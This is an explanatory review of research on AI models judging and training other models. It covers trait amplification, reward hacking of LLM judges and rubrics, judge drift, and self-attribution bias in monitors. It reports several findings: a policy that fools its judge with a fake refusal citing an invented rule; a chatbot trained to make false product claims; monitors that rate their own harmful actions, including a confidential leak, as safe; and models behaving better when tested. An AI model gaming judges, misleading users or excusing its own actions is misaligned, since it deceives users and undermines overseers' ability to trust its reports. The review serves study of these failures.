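*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the third premise. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, then trained each successive model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points above the first model with the trait.

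They compared three kinds of training. In the first, a model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In the second, it learned from free-form documents its predecessor wrote, as a small-scale version of pretraining on a web full of AI text. Both normally restarted from the original model at every cycle, so only the text carried over. The third used direct preference optimization, with the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and normally continued from the latest model.

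Imitating answers rarely strengthened a trait. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. One model's luckiness trait grew when the model started from 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when it started from 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated their amplified runs from the same first model with new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait. When they also retrained the first model, only one of 170 did. But many of the retrained models never acquired the trait properly, which left little to amplify.

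Documents gave similar results, with 12 cases of amplification in 270 trials. Five involved bliss, five involved pessimism about Nvidia, and two involved misalignment. Some of these did recur when the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size.

With preference training, by contrast, lucky and bliss grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes almost to their limit. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a large dataset for each cycle and no learning rate decay, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

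Traits did not grow when the researchers ran the document training without restarts, so continuing from the latest model is not enough to cause growth. Based on the formula, this is probably because a model that imitates its own output has no reward to maximize, so it should reproduce what it already does, apart from sampling error. Preference training moves the model toward the winning answers and away from the losing ones, and each cycle moves it further. Traits also grew when the losing answers came from the model two generations back, because the newer model still showed slightly more of the trait.

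When a trait became extreme, the writing usually became incoherent. In the imitation runs that amplified a trait, lucky models ended up writing strings of emojis and hopeless ones repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural limit on amplification, because people would notice it. The limit was weaker in preference training, where most of the lucky models still scored well for coherence, though their sentences became much shorter. In the runs that stayed coherent, the range of plausible next words widened as the trait grew, whereas the sharpening in the numerical example would have narrowed it. The models were expressing the trait in more ways, so a preference for predictable text cannot fully explain the amplification.

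The researchers always set the newest model's answer as the winner instead of having a judge choose, and used GPT-4o-mini only to measure the result. The experiment therefore shows what a constant preference for the latest outputs would do, but not that real judges have one. A judge that rated the advice as increasingly silly would have started choosing the original model's answers, and the trait would have stopped growing.

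The training sets were also tiny. After the first cycle, the main preference runs used 40 to 160 pairs per cycle, and 12 questions measured each trait. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work that found more amplification, including a study in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles, and a theoretical argument that repeated learning strengthens whatever bias a model starts with. Their own results suggest that runaway growth is unlikely when models only imitate one another, but quite possible when a consistent preference drives training that never restarts.

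### OpenAI's goblins

A quirk spread through several generations of a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. Few people found this alarming, and the company found the cause only after the habit became more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

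ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task that did and did not mention such creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Creature metaphors occurred alongside playful writing or were mistaken for it, and the reward strengthened both, which is the covariance that Shapira and colleagues describe.

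The habit also spread beyond the setting where the model was rewarded for it. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model wrote the rewarded phrase more often, the company reused some of that output as training examples, and the next round of training made the model even more likely to use the phrase. Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins or gremlins, and further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

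OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

The case shows that a small, unintended preference in a reward can pass into a model, spread to other settings and reappear in a later model. How much of this was compounding is less clear, because the faulty reward may still have been in use for part of GPT-5.5's training, and OpenAI does not separate its effect from that of the reused text. Nor is the case evidence that judges favor their own writing, since OpenAI does not say whether a model or people supplied the Nerdy reward. The quirk was also easy to find because anyone can search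 for the word "goblin". A slight tendency to hedge, or to trust a certain kind of argument, would be harder to find because there is no such keyword to search for.

### Starting again from the original

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. In their experiments, restarting from the original model removed most of the growth, but restarting also discards improvements. In the numerical example, an answer's quality multiplies its weight by $e^{10q/\beta}$ over ten continued rounds with a fixed judge, but by only $e^{q/\beta}$ in a restarted round.

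A developer could recover the lost quality by reducing the penalty $\beta$ to a tenth and training once from the original, but the formula then gives exactly the same policy as ten continued rounds with a fixed judge, and the quirk returns to 69%. Restarting limits the total pressure on the policy and prevents the loop with an updated judge from accelerating, but it does not change how much favor comes with each unit of merit. With an updated judge, restarting also stops working if the pressure in each round is too strong, because the cap on the exponent, $1/(1-\lambda/\beta)$, rises to 10 when $\lambda/\beta$ is 0.9 and no longer exists when $\lambda/\beta$ reaches 1.

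*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a similar trade-off in practice. The researchers trained a small policy for four rounds, each time fitting a new reward model to preferences on the policy's latest answers. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters. Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover after learning to exploit an early reward model's flaws.

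The reward models tended to improve from round to round, especially when Wolf and colleagues trained them on the preferences from all rounds so far, whereas the updated judge in the numerical example got worse. The reward models learned from a fixed outside standard, so each update could correct errors in the last. A judge that learns only from the policy it is grading has no outside standard to correct its errors against.

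Also, restarting resets only the model's weights. If the developer keeps the last generation's answers as training data, the new model can learn the quirk from them. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, text alone preserved a trait through 20 restarts, though it rarely made the trait stronger. So OpenAI had to clean its training data as well as remove the reward.

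## Drift from human standards

Drift from human standards is a growing gap between what the judge rewards and what people, on reflection, rate as good. A quirk such as mentioning goblins in metaphors does little harm. It can spread through several generations of models without the judge's ratings differing from users' in any important way, as long as answers stay as accurate and useful as before. A quirk that makes answers worse can contribute to drift, but drift can also happen without a single visible habit, as when answers become slightly vaguer, more agreeable and less accurate all at once.

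*PromptOps* (2026) describes a related problem, "judge drift", in which a fixed judge comes to agree less with human evaluation because the cases it sees have changed. This may happen when users start asking for different things. In training, the policy itself changes the cases as it moves toward answers that score well, which may be unlike any on which people had checked the judge.

### A rising score and a flat one

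*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, credit from the judge's biases, and random noise. Suppose a judge gives one extra point to answers that end with a confident summary, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 70%. The average score rises by half a point even if the answers are no better. If the summaries replace useful content, quality falls while the score rises. To detect this, researchers look for a judge's score that climbs while an independent measure of quality stays flat or drops.

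A gap between two measures at one moment is weaker evidence than a divergence over time, because one judge may give higher scores overall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole curve and so cannot make one curve rise while the other falls. A bias that depends on the answers can, however. If the second judge penalizes long answers, its scores will fall as the policy writes longer ones, whether or not people mind the length. The divergence is therefore only as informative as the independent measure, which in many experiments is another language model.

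### Ten rounds of self-correction

An early demonstration involved no training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translate 100 sentences into English from each of four languages, such as Yoruba and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation, which determined a score from −25 to 0, and then wrote a revision. It kept the revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations increasingly high scores, while an automatic metric that compared them with reference translations showed no improvement.

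A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first round and after the tenth. GPT-4's overestimate of its own work grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated mice that had recovered from diabetes as rats that had developed it. It changed the wording in two revisions without correcting the mistake, then gave itself a perfect score.

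The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to a second automatic metric. In another task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts. Counting the concepts with a program showed real progress, but less than the models reported.

The rule for keeping revisions makes the models' self-ratings look more biased than they are. A revision was kept only if it scored higher, so a model's rating of its work could never fall, and even an unbiased judge with noisy scores would keep revisions it had overrated by chance. The same applies when a model picks the best of several candidates. Llama 2 7B overestimated its translations by 8.8 points when it wrote one and by 20.9 when it chose among 32. Noise may explain much of this increase, but the problem remains for developers because training also selects the answers that the judge overrates.

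### Surface features that models like and people don't

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether judges overrate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each exaggerated answer with a plainer version, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general-purpose models judged the same pairs.

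On average, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where random choices would disagree on half. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement was only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The general-purpose judges preferred the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

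These tests involved no policy, so they show which way training would push a model but not how far. They also suggest that a judge can acquire such preferences without favoring AI writing. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have turned this slight tendency, which might have had nothing to do with the jargon itself, into a strong preference.

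Retraining partly fixed the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, and the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for flattery and list formatting, because the models had not been overrating those features and the new examples overcorrected them.

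### More convincing or more correct

Mathematics removes the doubt about the second measure, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In the self-play experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small Qwen model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The judge's pass rate climbed while accuracy, measured by a program that had no part in the training, stayed near 20%.

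Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $T$ the share of right answers that it accepts. The pass rate is $aT+(1-a)F$, and subtracting accuracy gives

$$\text{Gap}=(1-a)F-a(1-T)$$

Roytburg and colleagues define bias by the same subtraction, but with a model's vote for itself in place of acceptance. The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. Training raised $F$ from 65% to 91% and hardly changed $a$, so the gap reached 0.74 of a possible 0.80.

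The accuracy was so low because the researcher had suppressed the model's reasoning to produce many wrong answers that the judge could accept. When the models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. There was no inflation on a test of factual truthfulness. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, where a developer also most needs an accurate judge.

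Self-preference does not explain the result, because judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel that required all three families to agree still passed 55% of them in the most favorable run. When the panel supplied the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with no obvious quirk apart from their arithmetic errors. A control run that rewarded matching the known answer produced no inflation, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not the training algorithm.

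The effect was less consistent in another model family. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the effect appeared in three of five runs.

### When the second judge is fooled too

Reasoning before a verdict might make a judge harder to fool. Liu and colleagues tested this in training, but their gold standard was a language model, gpt-oss-120b. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring while others scored directly. They then trained three policies on rewards from the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

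Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern. They eventually earned the highest possible reward, 9, while their gold-standard scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score also rose, with a sharp increase after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so the usual test showed no problem.

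When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained, and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that the researchers inspected. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy did not help gpt-oss-120b detect it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in the creative writing section of a standard benchmark.

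Two rising scores are therefore poor evidence of improvement if both come from models, especially when one judge learned from the other. Reasoning judges trained without access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did not produce policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, which suggests that the judges that did had learned its weaknesses along with its standards.

Measuring a judge's agreement with the gold standard before training would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. These tests used ordinary answers, but training leads a model to the unusual ones on which a judge fails.

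### A good judge with a bad checklist

A judge can also apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and also scored them with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward climbed while the panel's score leveled off. When a model began to earn credit for a medical criterion, the panel unanimously rejected that credit in 39% of cases early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

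But the stronger judge did not solve the problem. On medical questions, three judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized errors or padding.

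*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes part of it to scoring answers by adding up points, which let the model make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. After training on medical rubrics, a small Qwen model's score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the score, but grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss.

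DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, applied both sets of criteria. A judge from the same family as the judge used for the training reward found a smaller loss, so a developer who evaluates with a related judge may underestimate drift. Choosing an unrelated judge is also difficult because judges can disagree. When two judges compared answers to science questions without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's answer 1% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90% of the time. Both judges preferred the trained model on writing and dialogue, so optimizing a rubric does not always make answers worse.

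### When people are the ones who are wrong

Human judgments are flawed too. Raters reward agreement with their own mistakes, and readers may prefer AI text when they don't know who wrote it. If a judge departs from human ratings because it catches errors that people miss, training on its verdicts improves the model. The definition of drift therefore refers to what people think on reflection, which can differ from their quick ratings.

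Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop where a chatbot could see the products' features and advised customers who could not. They trained one copy of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned more about how the purchase had turned out. A language model played the customers during training. Two hundred people then tried the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 5, once before and once after finding out whether they had bought what they needed.

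| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots look equally good on the immediate ratings, but the first had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the resolution a customer wanted. A judge that marked it down would have disagreed with the customers' immediate opinion but agreed with their later one.

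Experts' first impressions can mislead as well. In an earlier study, reviewers rated a model's research ideas above those of human researchers. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from an expected 6.00 to 4.13 after the experiments, while the human ideas' score went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse. But a judge that shared the experts' initial preference for the AI ideas would have seemed well aligned with human experts, even though that preference did not last once the ideas were tested.

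These designs suggest a way to tell drift from improvement. A developer can take answers from before and after training and find those on which the judge and quick human ratings disagree. If the task has a checkable answer, a program can show which was right. For other tasks, reviewers can rate the answers again once they know how the advice or experiment turned out, without knowing which model produced each answer. If the judge's ratings predict these later verdicts better than the quick human ratings do, the departure from the human ratings is an improvement. If they don't, and the judge's scores keep rising, the judge is drifting. The self-play result is clearly drift by this test. The rubric results probably are too, but no human reviewed the outcomes.

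*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two judges, GPT-6 and the paper's own JEV, on a set of 990 benchmark items. People who could not see the benchmarks' labels then reexamined every item on which at least one judge had contradicted the label, along with a sample on which both had matched it. On one benchmark, they sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV in one. Such a review can separate a judge's errors from faulty labels, as long as the reviewers can recognize the right answer.

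### Anchors outside the judge

Adding more model judges does not replace an outside standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a hierarchy of models evaluating other models' evaluations can become self-consistent while drifting from human judgment. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They were also lenient toward the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected.

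Reference answers give the judge something to compare against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that good references substantially raised the accuracy of 11 judges on five benchmarks. A model also improved more in training when it judged its own answers with a reference than when it judged them without one. In the translation experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily once their feedback came from a model that could see the reference translation, even though the feedback gave only the location, type and severity of their errors.

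However, a reference is only one good answer, so a judge may mark down a better one that looks different. If another model wrote the reference, the reward also reflects that model's preferences. Nobody can supply a reference for an open research question.

Checkable rewards protect best against drift where they exist. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also describes a way to get a similar benefit without a known solution, by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge could solve the problems with 93% accuracy, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the problem. Making it commit to an answer first cut this to 1.2%, although the policy's answer was visible in both cases.

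Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can do the task and its answer can be compared with the one it is grading. In a programming test, the smallest judge inflated scores slightly more when it had to commit first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. An essay has no final answer to compare, and even in mathematics, a correct number does not guarantee an honest or readable explanation.

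Human labels cover the remaining tasks, but a developer has to keep collecting them on new answers, because a judge that matched people on last year's answers may not match them on the current policy's. In *CulturalRiddles*, human annotators disagreed about correctness 8.4 times as often where the two judges disagreed, so labeling those answers is an efficient way to find hard cases. But labeling only those would miss every error that the judges share, so some labels must come from a random sample of all answers, including ones that all the judges liked.

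Periodic labels also have the weaknesses of quick ratings. To judge well, the shoppers needed to learn what they had bought, and the reviewers of research ideas needed someone else to spend about 100 hours working on each idea. For long projects, that information may arrive only after the developer has trained the next model.

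## When models review their own actions, copies and successors

An agent that edits code or handles email takes more steps than people can check, so developers have models review the work as it happens. The reviewer is often the model that did the work. For example, a coding agent may critique its own patch before submitting it, and an assistant may rate the risk of a command it is about to run. Developers also ask models to grade their successors and copies of themselves (the same model in a separate conversation).

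A model reviewing its own action can see in the conversation that it took that action. A copy starts with a new conversation but has the same training, and so the same preferences and gaps in knowledge. A successor has had its own training, although the older model may have supplied some of the data or rewards.

### One action in two conversations

Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate the same action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for it in ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each message in a chat carries a marker that attributes it to the user or the assistant, and chat models read the assistant's messages as their own. The researchers could therefore change an action's apparent author by moving it from one kind of message to the other while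 keeping its wording the same.

In the baseline, the first user message of a new conversation contains the action and a request to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model acts and rates its action in a single response.

The main experiments involved code. In the first, models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that encouraged insecure practices such as building database queries that attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches that followed this advice, and asked the model to rate the security risk or decide whether to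 approve the patch. Other experiments covered phishing emails, fake technical support and a simulated company where an assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents.

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC. If $s_+$ is the rating of a randomly chosen working patch and $s_-$ that of a randomly chosen broken one, then

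$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+=s_-)$$

GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately when they were presented as its own work. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, its ratings scored 0.99 in the baseline, where it saw the patches in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working and one broken patch, it ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in the baseline and 8% to 11% of the time in the other two formats.

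If GPT-5 had added two points to every patch's rating, the order would have stayed the same and so would the AUROC. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, perhaps partly because working patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on the ratings to catch broken code loses accuracy.

The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice when the patch appeared to be its own. This ratio does not show how many bad patches the model approved, since a rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

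In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The computer-use results are harder to interpret than the code results because, in some of the computer-use tests, the baseline question concerned a hypothetical action and the other formats concerned a completed one, which could affect the rating by itself. The researchers also left out cases in which the model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one.

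### Stating authorship and implying it

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Authorship labels also had only a modest effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment.

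Putting someone else's work in the assistant's message usually wasn't enough to produce the bias either. Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers had models rate each other's patches this way. It was strongest when a model rated its own patch in its own message. A preference for familiar text cannot explain this pattern by itself, because the model had also written the patch in the baseline, where it rated the patch lower. A prompt that made models more lenient in general cannot explain it either, because that would have raised the ratings of other models' patches as well.

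There were exceptions. Some models still rated actions in the phishing and technical support scenarios as less risky when the actions appeared as theirs, although no tested model had produced those scenarios. When an essay they had not written appeared as their own, seven of the ten models rated it more harshly, including Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74 points.

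Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to commitment in people, who often defend a decision because they made it, but leave the mechanism to future work. One possible explanation is that a language model learns to continue text plausibly, and in most text a person who has just chosen a course of action stands by it. The model could then show the bias just by staying consistent with its earlier actions in the conversation, without any drive to protect itself.

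Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before it rated code for risk. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that it weakened because they had removed the reasoning that originally led to the action, which made the conversation look less like one the model would have produced itself.

### Why fixed examples hide the problem

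Developers usually test a monitor, a model that watches for bad actions, on a fixed set of labeled examples, which often come from people or other models. This saves work because developers can label the examples once and use them to compare many monitors. But these tests don't have the monitor judge an action it has just taken, which is when self-attribution bias is strongest.

Testing a model only on another model's patches can make a follow-up question look like a safer way to get a review than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared in Sonnet's own previous message. GPT-5 scored only 0.92 in the same format on patches it had written itself. These are different judges, but GPT-5 was not simply worse at judging code, since it scored 0.99 on its own patches in the baseline.

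The mistake can matter a lot once a developer sets a threshold. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.99, which puts their centers about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The developer chooses a threshold that stops 95% of the bad patches in the fixed collection. If the model then reviews its own work and rates bad patches higher, so that the AUROC falls by 0.10 to 0.89, the same threshold stops only about 54% of them. This is an idealized calculation, not a result from the experiment.

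To find the problem, a developer has to let the monitor act, ask it to review those actions in the format it will use in practice, and find out independently which actions were bad. For code, tests can identify the bad actions automatically. For most other work, people would have to label new actions every time the model changed.

### Starting a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and having the model review them there. The reviewer then has the same information, but the action no longer appears to be its own previous message. This is better than telling the model to be fair, because the problem comes mainly from where the action appears.

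Developers have some reason to prefer a follow-up question. It is simple to implement and cheaper than a new conversation, because the model can reuse calculations it stored while first reading the conversation instead of processing the transcript again. For a long session, a developer may be tempted to save money by giving the reviewer a summary instead of the full transcript. But if the agent wrote the summary, the reviewer would be judging the agent's account of its work, which would probably omit any mistake the agent failed to notice.

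The experiments did not cover this situation. The tasks were simple, and models wrote each coding patch in a single step. Khullar and colleagues did not study sessions with many steps or the effect of shortening a long transcript, and they had only limited evidence from cases where models took extremely harmful actions on their own.

Starting a new conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the reviewer is a copy of the author. It may still recognize the author's style, prefer its familiar phrasing, or accept an argument that its training makes attractive. Removing these sources of bias would require changing the reviewer as well as the conversation.

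### Do Claude models go easy on Claude?

Anthropic often has Claude models grade transcripts of other Claude models, so it tests whether they are more lenient toward Claude models. For the April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic collected artificial transcripts of an agent. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. Each grader scored how safe the agent's behavior was. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, and the researchers measured how much the attribution changed the score.

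They repeated the test with and without reminding the grader that it was Claude, and with and without having it reason before scoring. A small Claude model that was not among the graders had written all the transcripts, so no grader was reading its own work. Anthropic ran the test again for its May 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Grader | Favor for transcripts attributed to Claude, on a ten-point scale |
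|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 points, statistically significant |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No measurable favor in any variant |

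These effects are small, and Opus 4.8's result is reassuring about what the test measures. But the test changes only the stated author, which also had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. By design, it cannot detect leniency that depends on which model actually wrote the text. When a Claude model grades another in an audit, the transcript contains Claude's writing, which the grader might find familiar with or without a label.

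An average can also hide which transcripts the grader favors. In the coding experiments, the extra credit went mostly to bad work. If half of Anthropic's transcripts contained an unacceptable action and the grader was lenient only toward those, an average of 0.2 points would mean 0.4 points on the transcripts that matter most. Reporting results separately for acceptable and unacceptable transcripts would show whether this happened.

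### When a model is one of the candidates

A more obvious conflict of interest arises when a judge must choose among several options and one of them is labeled as its own. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can generate such tests automatically. A researcher describes a behavior, and a model invents scenarios that might provoke it, simulates the user and any tools in each scenario, and scores the transcript. In one type of scenario, the tested model must pick the best of several abstracts for a research paper. The abstracts are about equally good, but one carries a note that the tested model wrote it.

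The researchers used Bloom to measure this bias and three other behaviors in 16 models from several developers. They also studied four Claude models more closely, and Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of them. The four ranked in the same order as in an earlier Anthropic evaluation with a similar setup. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every version of the test, but the order of the other three changed considerably with the amount of reasoning the evaluating model did.

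Reasoning reduced the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The bias fell because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. This may explain why reasoning helped here but not reliably in the coding experiments, since a label naming the model as the author draws attention to the conflict and an ordinary follow-up question does not. Declining to judge also works only if someone else can take over, so it is not an option for a monitor that has to approve or block an action.

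Bloom has a similar problem, because its judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was also one of the four Claude models under test. The same model wrote the scenarios and conducted the conversations. Its scores tracked human scores fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on 40 transcripts covering a range of behaviors. This was the highest correlation of any judge the researchers tried, but they had refined the judging prompts partly by studying the Claude judges' errors.

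Models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test. Sonnet 4.5 showed self-preference less often in transcripts where it seemed aware of the evaluation. Excluding those transcripts, along with unrealistic or invalid ones, raised the measured rate slightly. A low score on Bloom therefore does not guarantee an equally low rate in real work.

### Copies with the same character

A model can be a poor check on its copy even if it shows no favoritism. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges trained to have different characters. Judges with different characters gave different scores to the same stories. They only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or family, and judges from the same family as a story's author were no better at recognizing the author's character.

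A judge's character mostly changed its general standard and added only a little to the extra credit it gave related models. If that holds outside stories, a developer who swaps one reviewer for a copy with a different character could get different verdicts on everyone's work, including work by unrelated models. A test for favoritism would miss this because it only compares how one judge treats different authors.

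Garg is particularly concerned about models that supervise close relatives. Other research suggests that a model can predict its own behavior better than an outside model can, which makes a close relative attractive as a monitor. But the relative may share the model's dispositions, values and blind spots. If training has made a model too trusting of official-looking instructions, its copy may understand why the model followed a comment planted in the code and still judge the action acceptable.

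### Older models grading newer ones

Developers already rely on models to judge their successors. For the Mythos Preview card, a version of Opus 4.6 judged how well Mythos Preview and three earlier Claude models followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. It read about 1,000 simulated conversations per model and rated 15 qualities, such as honesty and avoidance of harm, from −3 to +3. Mythos Preview scored higher than every earlier model on eight qualities and about level with the next best on the other seven. The next month, Opus 4.7 judged Opus 4.8 in the same way, and Opus 4.8 was best or statistically level with the best on all 15.

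Neither grader rated its own model clearly above the newer one on any quality. This is evidence against a simple bias toward the grader's own model, but not against a bias toward Claude models in general. Every model compared was a Claude model, so a bias that raised all their scores equally would not change the ranking.

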